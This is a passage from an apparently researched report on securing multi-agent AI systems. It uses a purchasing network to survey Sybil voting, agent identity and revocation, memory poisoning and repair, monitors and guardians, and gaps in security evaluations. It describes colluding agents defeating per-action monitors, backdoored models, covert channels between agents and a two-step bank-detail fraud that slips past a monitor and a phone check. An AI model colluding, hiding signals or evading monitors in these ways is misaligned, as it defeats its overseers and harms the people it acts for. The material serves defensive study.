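The limit on hostile votes is meaningful only if the manufacturer knows how many members there are and how many of them one party could control. That requires identities tied to owners, and a way to verify that each message comes from the identity it names. If the engineers skip message signing, an attacker at the relay can forge all seven votes without controlling any reviewer.

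Limits on what an agent may do require fewer assumptions than voting does. A reviewing agent without payment credentials can't pay anyone, whether it is the only hostile reviewer or one of seven. The gateway must identify the agent making each request, but it doesn't need an estimate of f. The manufacturer should therefore have these limits working before it relies on any vote.

Identity is the weak point among agents that don't know each other. Reid and colleagues report that the technical standards for agent credentials are mature, but that no widely trusted issuer exists to make the credentials meaningful. They compare this to the gap that Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free certificates automatically. They also found no deployed reputation system that resists Sybil attacks. For now, even a good voting protocol has no reliable count of its members when it runs among unknown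 agents on the open web.

Revocation depends on a record of who delegated what to whom. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) explains why a list of current permissions isn't enough. Suppose the manufacturer lets the orchestrator prepare payments, and the orchestrator passes that permission to a child agent. In a second case, the manufacturer has also given the child the same permission directly. If the manufacturer now revokes the orchestrator's permission, the child must stop in the first case but may continue in the second. The list of agents that may prepare payments is identical in both cases before the revocation, so it doesn't show whether the child must stop.

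Choi and colleagues also proved that, without revocation, a system needs to store only one bit per agent for each kind of permission. They showed that with revocation, and with agents free to delegate to one another, the requirement grows with the square of the number of agents. For the manufacturer's nine agents, that is up to about 81 bits instead of nine, which is trivial to store.

The harder part is keeping the record accurate and using it, and ordinary software should do both. In one test, four models saw short extracts from histories of grants and revocations. The histories were paired so that the correct decision for one was the opposite of the correct decision for the other. The models got both decisions right in at most 2 of 16 pairs, but in 15 or 16 when the benchmark also supplied the correct decision. Missing information explains only some of the failures, because models also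 gave wrong answers from records that were sufficient to produce the right answers in tests.

Cancelling a permission doesn't stop work that has already started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) requires the system to finish, block or reauthorise anything still in progress under the old permission, such as a payment waiting in a queue. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) separates the authority an agent has received from the part it may currently use, so an alarm about one agent can restrict others in its chain before anyone formally revokes a permission.

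The order to stop also has to arrive. Reid and colleagues say there is no reliable way to announce that a credential is no longer valid without a central authority in touch with everyone who might check it. The usual remedy is short expiry times, which work poorly for long-running agents. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a protocol in which a descendant's authority lapses within a fixed time after its parent stops sending a regular signal, or heartbeat. An attacker at the relay then can't keep a stopped agent's descendants working by blocking the order to stop, but it can still halt honest agents by blocking the heartbeats they depend on.

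### Where the constraints conflict

If reviewers encrypt their votes for the orchestrator alone, the relay can't read a supplier's prices, but neither can a monitor looking for fraud. Sending every message to the monitor as well solves this, but lets an attacker steal everything from one place. Schroeder de Witt warns that more monitoring may also intrude on the privacy of the people agents act for. If the monitor gets only the few fields it needs, software has to choose them. Reid and colleagues note that agents told to keep something private routinely reveal it while being helpful, for instance by explaining why they turned down a proposed date.

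Strong identity lets its issuer exclude a firm or vouch for one that doesn't exist. If the manufacturer required two issuers to vouch for the same owner, neither could invent a firm alone, but either could exclude one. If it accepted a credential from either issuer, a single issuer could invent a firm, but both would have to refuse a firm to exclude it.

Using different models brings in more developers, more training data and more companies that handle the files. Suppose, for illustration, that each model has an independent 2% chance of carrying the same attacker's backdoor. A panel that runs one model then has a 2% chance of being entirely under that attacker's control. With three models in groups of three, two and two seats, the attacker needs two of the models to reach four votes, which has a probability of about 0.12%. But the chance that at least one model is compromised rises to 5.9%,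 and one compromised reviewer can leak prices if it has any way to send them out. The manufacturer can therefore use diversity to protect the vote without making leaks much more likely only if it also cuts off the reviewers' outside connections.

Attestation lets the manufacturer rely less on the hosting company and more on Intel or AMD. Splitting the agents between Intel and AMD chips adds little useful diversity, because the physical attacks of 2025 exploited the same weakness in both.

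### Two adversaries at once

The table's last column can help identify pairs of constraints that can fail together. This risk exists whenever one constraint relies on a party that is an adversary in the other's row.

Suppose the manufacturer shares a registry with nine other firms. Each firm has one vote on whether a supplier is in good standing, and a majority decides. Every vote is signed, and the registry's operator checks who owns each member before admitting it. The operator also needs a colleague's signature to change any agent's instructions.

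Now the operator turns hostile and admits eleven invented firms, each with its own key, a separate owner on file and one vote. Together they hold 11 of the 21 votes, so they can approve any supplier. The Sybil defence fails because it relied on the operator to verify owners. The defence against operators covered instructions but did not require a second signature for admissions. Requiring one would help, as would a public log of admissions that an outside auditor compares with company records, though the auditor would then have to be trusted too.

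A pair of hostile agents can also defeat a monitor that works well against one. In *ORBIT*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) measured this with agents that fixed several problems in one codebase. A single compromised agent succeeded in its attack 72% of the time with no defence, and 12% of the time when a smaller model judged each action. Two colluding agents succeeded 30% of the time with or without the monitor. A guardian agent that took account of earlier actions did no better, and the pair succeeded 34% of the time against it. The small samples could hide a modest effect, but not one like the 60-point drop for a single attacker. Hagag and colleagues explain that each colluding agent's actions could look harmless when judged separately.

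The same thing could happen in the purchasing network. One hostile agent changes the telephone number in a supplier's record, a routine edit. A month later, another hostile agent reports that the supplier has new bank details. The rules require a person to confirm the change by telephone, so an honest clerk rings the number on file, and the attacker answers. The monitor registers only two ordinary edits, and the clerk has followed the rule against hostile content exactly. To prevent this, the gateway has to connect the two changes and refuse any confirmation made through new contact details.

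A defence chosen for one adversary may have no effect on another, even without collusion. In *ORBIT*, a warning in the agents' instructions cut compliance with harmful browsing requests from 36% to 7% for one model. A similar warning had no measurable effect on a compromised agent, which is unsurprising because that agent was serving someone else's goals.

### Five questions for any defence

*SoK*, the September 2026 review by Yang and colleagues, sets out five questions about any defence and calls the answers a contract. One rule in the purchasing network is that the gateway accepts a supplier's bank details only from that supplier's own registered agent. The contract for that rule is below.

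- Which path does it block? It blocks the route from a false notice in the trade directory to a payment. It doesn't block an attacker who steals the supplier's key, so money can still reach the wrong account by another route.
- What can it observe? The gateway sees an account number and where that number came from. It can't see why the reviewers voted as they did, so it offers no protection against a bad choice of supplier.
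- When can it intervene, and how? It can refuse a payment before the bank sends the money. A rule that checked accounts in a weekly audit would observe just as much, but too late.
- What does it trust? It relies on the registry, the records of where data came from, and the gateway.
- What can the manufacturer recover if the rule fails? It can restore the old account number from a log and stop payments that the bank hasn't sent. It also needs a way to check that no other false numbers remain.

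The first question is easy to answer too generously. For example, a filter may stop nearly every hostile message between two agents while the same instructions still pass between them through shared memory.

### What an attack leaves behind

Removing the false notice and isolating the agent that read it stop the attack from spreading, but copied notes, inherited permissions and queued payments remain. Yang and colleagues say recovery means finding all of these, revoking the inherited permissions, repairing what agents stored, and verifying that the system is secure again.

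Planted information is much easier to remove when a system records the source of what it saves. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) ran six current models as an office assistant through 60 simulated sessions and planted false details and instructions in the documents they read. At the end, Motwani told the system to remove everything that came from the hostile documents. Without source records, 67% to 93% of the planted items that a model had saved remained, because its notes didn't show where they came from. (The rest had already been overwritten.) With source records, none remained.

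The alternative, searching memory for text that looks hostile, works badly. *memorywire* (2026) tested it on a memory store with 30 planted entries. The score combined removing the bad entries, keeping the good ones and preventing the bad ones from returning, so doing nothing and deleting everything both scored zero. Detectors of suspicious content scored 0.036. They look for signs such as typical attack phrases and leaked passwords, and a plausible false fact contains neither. Recording each entry's source and being able to restore an earlier state worked far better, though the same team designed both the memory format and the benchmark.

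Deleting too much is a common failure. In *MemSecBench* (2026), 86.3% of poisoned cases passed the test for removing the hostile memory, but only 62.5% passed the test for preserving harmless ones. Motwani didn't measure this damage, but the labels in that experiment were so coarse that a genuine fact noted in the same session as a hostile document would also have been deleted.

Cleaning the memory may leave the wrong conclusion in place. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an agent that had to name a button on a web page and had three poisoned memories supporting the same wrong answer. After one repair method deleted all three, the agent gave the wrong answer again. Correcting it required going back to the affected steps, looking at the page again and redoing the reasoning from there. The manufacturer would therefore need to correct the account number and repeat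 every vote that took place after a reviewer read the false notice.

Some effects can't be undone. The bank may not return the money, and a rival that has learned a price will still know it. Other effects are outside the manufacturer's control, such as a false record that has spread to registries and marketplaces run by other firms. Reid and colleagues point to the circuit breakers that halt trading on financial markets as a model, but nobody has built an equivalent that works across agent platforms, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for triggering one.

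### What security costs in finished work

Motwani's experiment also measured how much security interfered with the assistant's normal work. In one condition, the models saw a label on each memory showing whether it came from the user or from outside, but nothing enforced the labels. In another, software also prevented outside information from triggering an action until the user had confirmed it. The table shows how often planted items succeeded and, when there was no attack, how many requests the assistant completed correctly without involving the user.

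| Model | Attack success: no defence | Labels only | Enforced | Work completed: no defence | Labels only | Enforced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
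| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Four models finished more work with enforcement than with labels alone. The enforced version kept the user's statements separate from outside information. Without that separation, the system merged the user's answers with untrusted notes on the same subject, which made the merged notes untrusted, so cautious models asked the same question again.

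Every model ended at 86% because each genuine outside fact required one exchange with the user, and 15 of the 105 requests were the first to need such a fact. The number of exchanges therefore depends on how many different outside facts an agent uses, not on how often it uses them. For example, the user would confirm a new supplier's bank details once, and later orders from that supplier would need no further confirmation. But the simulated user always knew the right answer and approved only one bad request in ten. When the user approved half of them, attacks on Llama 4 Maverick succeeded 15% of the time. The planted texts were also simple and were not adapted to the defence.

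Agents can't ignore outside information, since many tasks depend on it. *ATrust* reports that defences with a fixed boundary between trusted and untrusted sources often make agents much less useful. Hagag and colleagues found a similar loss when a separate model read all tool output and passed on summaries. Because the summaries lost detail, the share of code problems the agents fixed fell by 9.2 percentage points, and this loss occurred whether or not anyone attacked.

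The monitor in the same experiments wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks, yet the agents finished about as much work as before because they retried. A less sensitive setting removed the false alarms but let a single compromised agent succeed 30% of the time instead of 12%. Retrying is an easy way to recover when agents write code, but a worse one when the action is a payment, because a hostile agent can also retry until something gets through.

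Defences may slow a system less than expected. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) combined four: isolation by the operating system, an AI judge, narrow permissions for each agent, and a protected log. Together they stopped 96% of harmful tool calls and typically added about a second. The AI judge accounted for all but 18 milliseconds of that delay, so speed is not a good reason for the manufacturer to leave out the other three.

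The judge's false alarms are harder to accept. Ge calculates that if one call in a hundred is an attack, fewer than a quarter of blocked calls would be attacks, even with the best judge a firm can run on its own computers, so a person reviewing them would mostly see harmless requests. The attackers in these tests knew nothing about the judge and didn't adapt to it.

A defence that makes agents much less capable doesn't guarantee security, either. Schroeder de Witt describes an attempt to disrupt secret signals between agents by rewording every message. A team of agents that wrote small computer games passed 15 of 50 tests without rewording and only three or four with it, yet some of the hidden channels survived. Another defence improved security with almost no loss of usefulness. Researchers gave seven agents in a simulated chemistry laboratory a false memory of having refused a malicious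 instruction and warned their colleagues. The share of runs without an explosion rose from 76.7% to 90.0%, and the agents accepted unusual but harmless requests as often as before. Both experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

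## Which threats evaluations leave out

A buyer comparing defences relies mostly on evaluations, in which researchers attack a system and record the results. Evaluations can't show how a system would cope with an attacker the researchers left out. Three reviews published in 2026 tallied which threats this research covers.

### What the audits counted

*SoK*, a September 2026 review by Yang and colleagues, identifies 44 works whose main contribution is to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Its appendix lists the adversary positions in each work. Many works include several positions, so the counts below add up to more than 44.

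| Where the adversary starts | Works that include it | Example in the purchasing network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inside the group, as one or more agents | 34 | A hostile reviewer |
| As an authorised user | 15 | An employee who makes a harmful request |
| Outside, controlling content or services | 10 | The author of a false notice in the trade directory |
| In shared infrastructure | 10 | Whoever controls the relay |
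| No explicit attacker | 2 | |

Of the 34 works with hostile members, 21 include no other adversary. Ten works cover infrastructure, but probably fewer test a dishonest hosting company, because that category also includes attackers who control only an orchestrator, a router or a shared memory. Only four of those ten also test a defence.

Membership was fixed in 42 of the 44 works. In the other two, agents could create further agents, but a single administrator still ran everything. Researchers can give one attacker several seats in a fixed group and watch how they vote, and studies of collusion do something close to this. But such a test can't establish whether a registry would have admitted the extra agents or what resources the attacker would have needed for each one, both of which a Sybil defence has to control.

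These counts show whether a work includes an adversary, but not how hard the researchers tried to make the attack succeed. They also leave out relevant work from other fields. Hardware researchers have broken the protected environments meant to keep hosts out, and Xiong and colleagues measured likely Sybils among the reviewers on three blockchains. So researchers study hostile hosts and Sybils, but they have seldom tested either in a working group of agents.

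Chu's survey of April 2026 sorted 116 papers into a grid by where attacks strike (seven layers) and how long they take (four time classes). Some papers went into more than one cell, making 144 assignments in total. Only nine of these (6.3%) were in the six cells for slow attacks on the top three layers, which are coordination between agents, the supply of tools and models, and governance. Slow attacks are those that outlast a single session, including backdoors and gradual drift.

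One author did all the coding, and nobody checked whether a second person would have coded the papers the same way. Chu claims precision only to within one paper per cell. Papers that were hard to place went in the lower layer and the faster class, which made the neglected area look emptier. But Chu also admitted 26 recent preprints because they dealt with thinly covered areas, which made it look fuller. The share stayed below 9% in a sensitivity analysis, so the papers in this corpus do seem to neglect these threats.

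The claim that these are also the most severe threats is weaker, because counting papers can't show how severe a threat is. Chu's three examples are covert collusion, corrupted long-term memory, and agents whose goals conflict with their owners'. Corrupted memory seems to belong to a lower layer of the survey's own scheme, outside the neglected area.

Chu also reported that no benchmark in the survey tested slow attacks, but at least one benchmark now does. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentLAB, which has 644 attack cases. Its memory attacks plant false memories in one phase and exploit them in a later scenario. Motwani's experiment with planted memories ran for 60 sessions. But AgentLAB tests only single agents.

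Baek and colleagues examined 22 studies that attacked agents and released at least some of their materials, such as code or attack texts. Sixteen of these studies tested single agents, and only seven tested a defence. Ten of the 11 benchmarks they reviewed were also for single agents. The studies and benchmarks overlap heavily, so they aren't independent evidence, and the review left out experiments that released no materials. Baek and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to the studies they selected.

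Classifying studies also takes judgement. Both September audits include the TAMAS benchmark, but *SoK* lists it as testing a defence and Baek and colleagues don't. Such disagreements could explain a difference of one or two studies between audits, but not the gap between 34 and ten.

### What the makers of agents disclose

These audits cover research papers, while *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers products. It collected public information about 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. It looked for 45 facts about each agent, or 1,350 in total, and found nothing for 227. Of the 240 facts about safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 (56%) were missing, compared with about 8% of the rest.

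Staufer and colleagues found that developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents studied. Only three agents, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex, had documented testing by outsiders. Developers shared capability benchmark results for only nine agents, but they described their products at length, including prices, tools and intended tasks.

The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page reports that 13 of the indexed agents operated at the highest levels of autonomy, but developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them. For the other nine, a buyer could at best read about tests of the underlying model, which don't cover what happens once the model has tools, a memory and permission to act.

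An empty entry doesn't prove that nobody ran a test, because the Index used only public information and its authors did no testing. They invited every company to correct its entries, but only four of the 30 replied with substantive comments. The data is also nearly a year old, so some developers may have published more since.

Published results may still not cover the adversaries a buyer faces. According to Staufer and colleagues, the leading AI companies report mainly on catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse, while makers of business platforms treat safety mostly as data security and legal compliance. A manufacturer could read both kinds of report without learning whether four reviewers would fail together.

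### Exclusions that overlap

Research papers are usually much clearer about their limits. This table compares four from 2026.

| Paper | Attacker tested | Left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | One participant with genuine credentials | Hosts and infrastructure, stolen credentials, collusion, software supply |
| Laws and colleagues | Hostile agents that don't work together | Model weights, physical infrastructure, the user, collusion |
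| Cai and colleagues | Someone who has already taken over one agent through its inputs | The hosting server, its operating system, the company network, physical attacks |
| Hagag and colleagues | Harmful requests, one compromised agent, colluding agents | Attackers who adapt to the defence |

Each of these choices is reasonable on its own. Liu and colleagues, for example, compare a harmless and a hostile version of the same task, so they need to keep everything else the same. If the host could also misbehave, they couldn't tell which party had caused the difference.

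These exclusions overlap. The first three papers all assume a trustworthy host, so a manufacturer that adopted all their proposed defences would still have no evidence that it was protected against a dishonest hosting company. Laws and colleagues rule out collusion, which also rules out Sybils, because a single owner can coordinate all of its identities.

Hagag and colleagues do test collusion, but they use fixed attack templates and warn that this probably makes the defences look better than they are. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and found that the overestimate can be very large.

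### One name for several measurements

Thirteen of the 44 works in *SoK* calculate an attack success rate. The name suggests that a reader can rank them, but they count different events. Suppose researchers run the purchasing network 100 times, and a false notice about bank details misleads exactly one of the seven reviewers in 40 of those runs. In four of the 40, the money goes to the wrong account. The attack success rate is then:

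- 5.7% if they count misled reviewers, since there were 700 chances to mislead one;
- 40% if they count runs in which the notice misled any reviewer;
- 4% if they count misdirected payments.

All three figures are correct. A developer advertising a defence could compare its own 4% with a competitor's 40%, even if the two systems were equally secure.

Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the stages separately. On their finance tasks, multiplying the average success rate of the first step by the average share of those successes that caused harm gives an end-to-end rate of roughly 56% without their guard and about 17% with it.

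Baek and colleagues recommend separating three outcomes of an attack: a change in what a model writes, a change in what an agent plans or does, and a verifiable unauthorised change outside the agent. They show why this matters by comparing two studies of how agents are connected. When He and colleagues tampered with messages to make agents give wrong answers, chains were especially vulnerable. In MAMA, a benchmark in which one agent tries to extract another's private data, chains generally leaked less than most other layouts. The results are compatible because a layout that limits leaks can still let false messages through. The attackers in the two studies also controlled different things.

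A success rate also doesn't show whether working in a group made the agents more vulnerable to the attack. *SoK* identifies 21 works whose attacks would also make sense against a single agent, but only six of them tested a single agent for comparison. The other 15 show that an attack works on a group, but that could be only because the underlying model is vulnerable to it.

Detailed logs don't necessarily solve this. Twenty of the 44 works examined the full record of each run, but Yang and colleagues found only one, Agent-BOM, that reported an explicit graph of which events depended on which. Without that information, the manufacturer might see that a reviewer read a false notice and a bad payment followed, but still not know which step to block. Even a graph needs to be checked by repeating the run without the suspected step.

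### Why good performance can hide bad security

A capability test measures whether agents can complete a task when everyone involved wants them to. Suppose the manufacturer tests its network on 1,000 ordinary purchases, and the network handles 990 correctly. In those purchases, no reviewer lied, no supplier registered under forty names, and the supervisor had no reason to approve a fraud, so the score would have been the same even if the network had no defence against these threats.

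Tests also usually have a single administrator. The researchers start every agent, write its instructions and run the machines, so nobody has to decide whether to admit an unknown agent or whether another firm's agent has the authority it claims. These tests leave out the threat of a dishonest host, because the researchers host the agents themselves.

An average score can also understate how often an attacker will succeed. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of ten kinds of forged delivery record, and the reviewers catch every forgery of nine kinds but only 80% of the tenth. Their average score is 98%. An attacker who discovers the weakness will submit only the tenth kind and succeed 20% of the time, compared with 2% across the whole test.

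Chu makes a similar argument about the layers of a system. A defence that reads only the replies from an agent's tools can't detect an attack that exists entirely in the model's weights, because the attack changes nothing the defence reads. A sensible attacker will choose whichever layer has no defence, so strong results on the other layers are weak evidence that the system is secure.

Better models help defend against some attacks, such as crude forgeries, so capability scores have some relevance to security. But the poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, and an owner may give a model more authority because it scored well.

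### Measuring attacks and finished work together

*ORBIT*, Hagag and colleagues' framework for testing groups of agents, runs each configuration with and without an attack, because a system that refuses every request would resist most attacks but be useless.

When there is an attack, *ORBIT* uses a language model to score each agent: 0 if it refused to take part, 0.5 if it planned harmful steps without carrying them out, and 1 if it carried them out. The attack succeeds if any agent scores 1. *ORBIT* also averages the scores to measure how far the attack spread. If one of seven reviewers carries out a harmful action, one only plans to, and five refuse, the attack succeeds with a spread of 1.5/7, or about 0.21.

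*ORBIT* measures the share of tasks that the agents complete correctly when there is no attack. It then reports how much each defence reduced attack success and how much it reduced completed work. These are all the results for the agents that fixed several problems in one codebase.

| Defence | Success of one compromised agent | Success of two colluding agents | Detectable loss of ordinary work |
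| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72% | 30% | |
| Warning in the agents' instructions | 64% | 40% | No |
| Monitor that judges each action | 12% | 30% | No |
| Guardian that also considers earlier actions | 12% | 34% | No |
| Separate model that reads tool output | 48% | 24% | 9.2 percentage points |

The two attack success rates under the monitor average 21%, which describes neither case. An attacker who can control two agents will use both, so the manufacturer should compare the defences by their worst results. The monitor still does better, with a worst result of 30%, but its advantage is much smaller than the comparison of 12% with 72% suggests.

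These figures are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 58% to 83% for the undefended compromised agent and 35% to 62% for the separate reading model. Because the intervals overlap, the data don't clearly show that the reading model helped, though it did cause a measurable loss of work. The language model's judgments of the attacks matched a human grader's in 91 of 100 sampled cases.

*ORBIT* can also compare an agent working alone with the same model in a group. When a Qwen model joined a team with an orchestrator, the share of harmful browsing requests that succeeded rose from 17% to 36%. The 15 works in *SoK* lack this comparison. But the *ORBIT* experiments don't include dishonest hosts or let anyone buy extra identities, so they cover only some of the purchasing network's adversaries.

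### Is the neglect proportionate?

Researchers have limited time and could reasonably spend it on attacks that happen in practice. If most real incidents involve hostile content, stolen credentials or tampered software, it may make sense that few researchers test dishonest hosts and Sybils.

Some evidence supports this. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of the 30 agents, and the documented security incidents were mostly prompt injection against agents that browse the web. Chu discusses in detail two real cases that came in through tools or software: a mail tool that secretly copied messages to an outsider, and a flaw that let a project file run code through GitHub Copilot. Agents also had few chances to interact with unfamiliar, hostile agents at the end of 2025. Twenty of the 30 supported MCP, but only six, all business platforms, could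 hand tasks to other agents through A2A.

Neither the Index nor Chu measures how often attackers steal agents' credentials, so that part of the argument remains largely untested. The Index mixes incidents with weaknesses that researchers reported, and it doesn't count victims. Chu chose cases to test a classification rather than to form a representative sample.

There is evidence that some of the threats evaluations leave out have already occurred. Someone at xAI with access to Grok's instructions changed them without authorisation, so the hostile insider is a documented threat. On all three blockchains that Xiong and colleagues examined, most of the reviewers looked like Sybils. That is far more direct evidence of an active problem than exists for many attacks that researchers test often.

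The argument also doesn't explain what researchers of multi-agent systems chose to test. Of the 44 works in *SoK*, 34 include hostile members, ten include hostile outside content, and ten include hostile infrastructure. If researchers had followed the incidents, hostile outside content would be the most common. Convenience is a more likely explanation, because telling one agent in a group to misbehave takes a few lines of text, while simulating a market that strangers can join takes much more work.

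Incident counts are biased towards attacks that people notice. A browser agent that follows instructions in a web page may do something visibly odd, but a hosting company can copy an agent's key without changing anything its customer can see, and forty suppliers with one owner look independent. If nobody has reported a hosting company stealing from its customers' agents, that may be because it hasn't happened or because nobody could detect it.

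Even reliable counts wouldn't settle how much attention each threat deserves, because the losses differ. Suppose the manufacturer faces 50 hostile documents a year, and each has a 2% chance of causing an £8,000 loss. The expected cost is £8,000 a year. A dishonest host that steals £2 million once in 200 years costs more on average, at £10,000 a year, but would almost certainly be missing from the manufacturer's own records. (These numbers are invented, and a real manufacturer would struggle to estimate the second risk at all.)

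It is fairly reasonable for evaluations to leave out threats from hosts, since hardware researchers already attack the relevant defences and an agent benchmark might add little. Leaving out Sybils is poorly justified because they are probably already common in agent markets. Yang and colleagues recommend testing groups whose agents have separate owners and can join, gain trust and be expelled. Evaluators could start by letting the attacker in an existing benchmark buy more identities at a stated price, then reporting how much it has to spend to change the group's decision.
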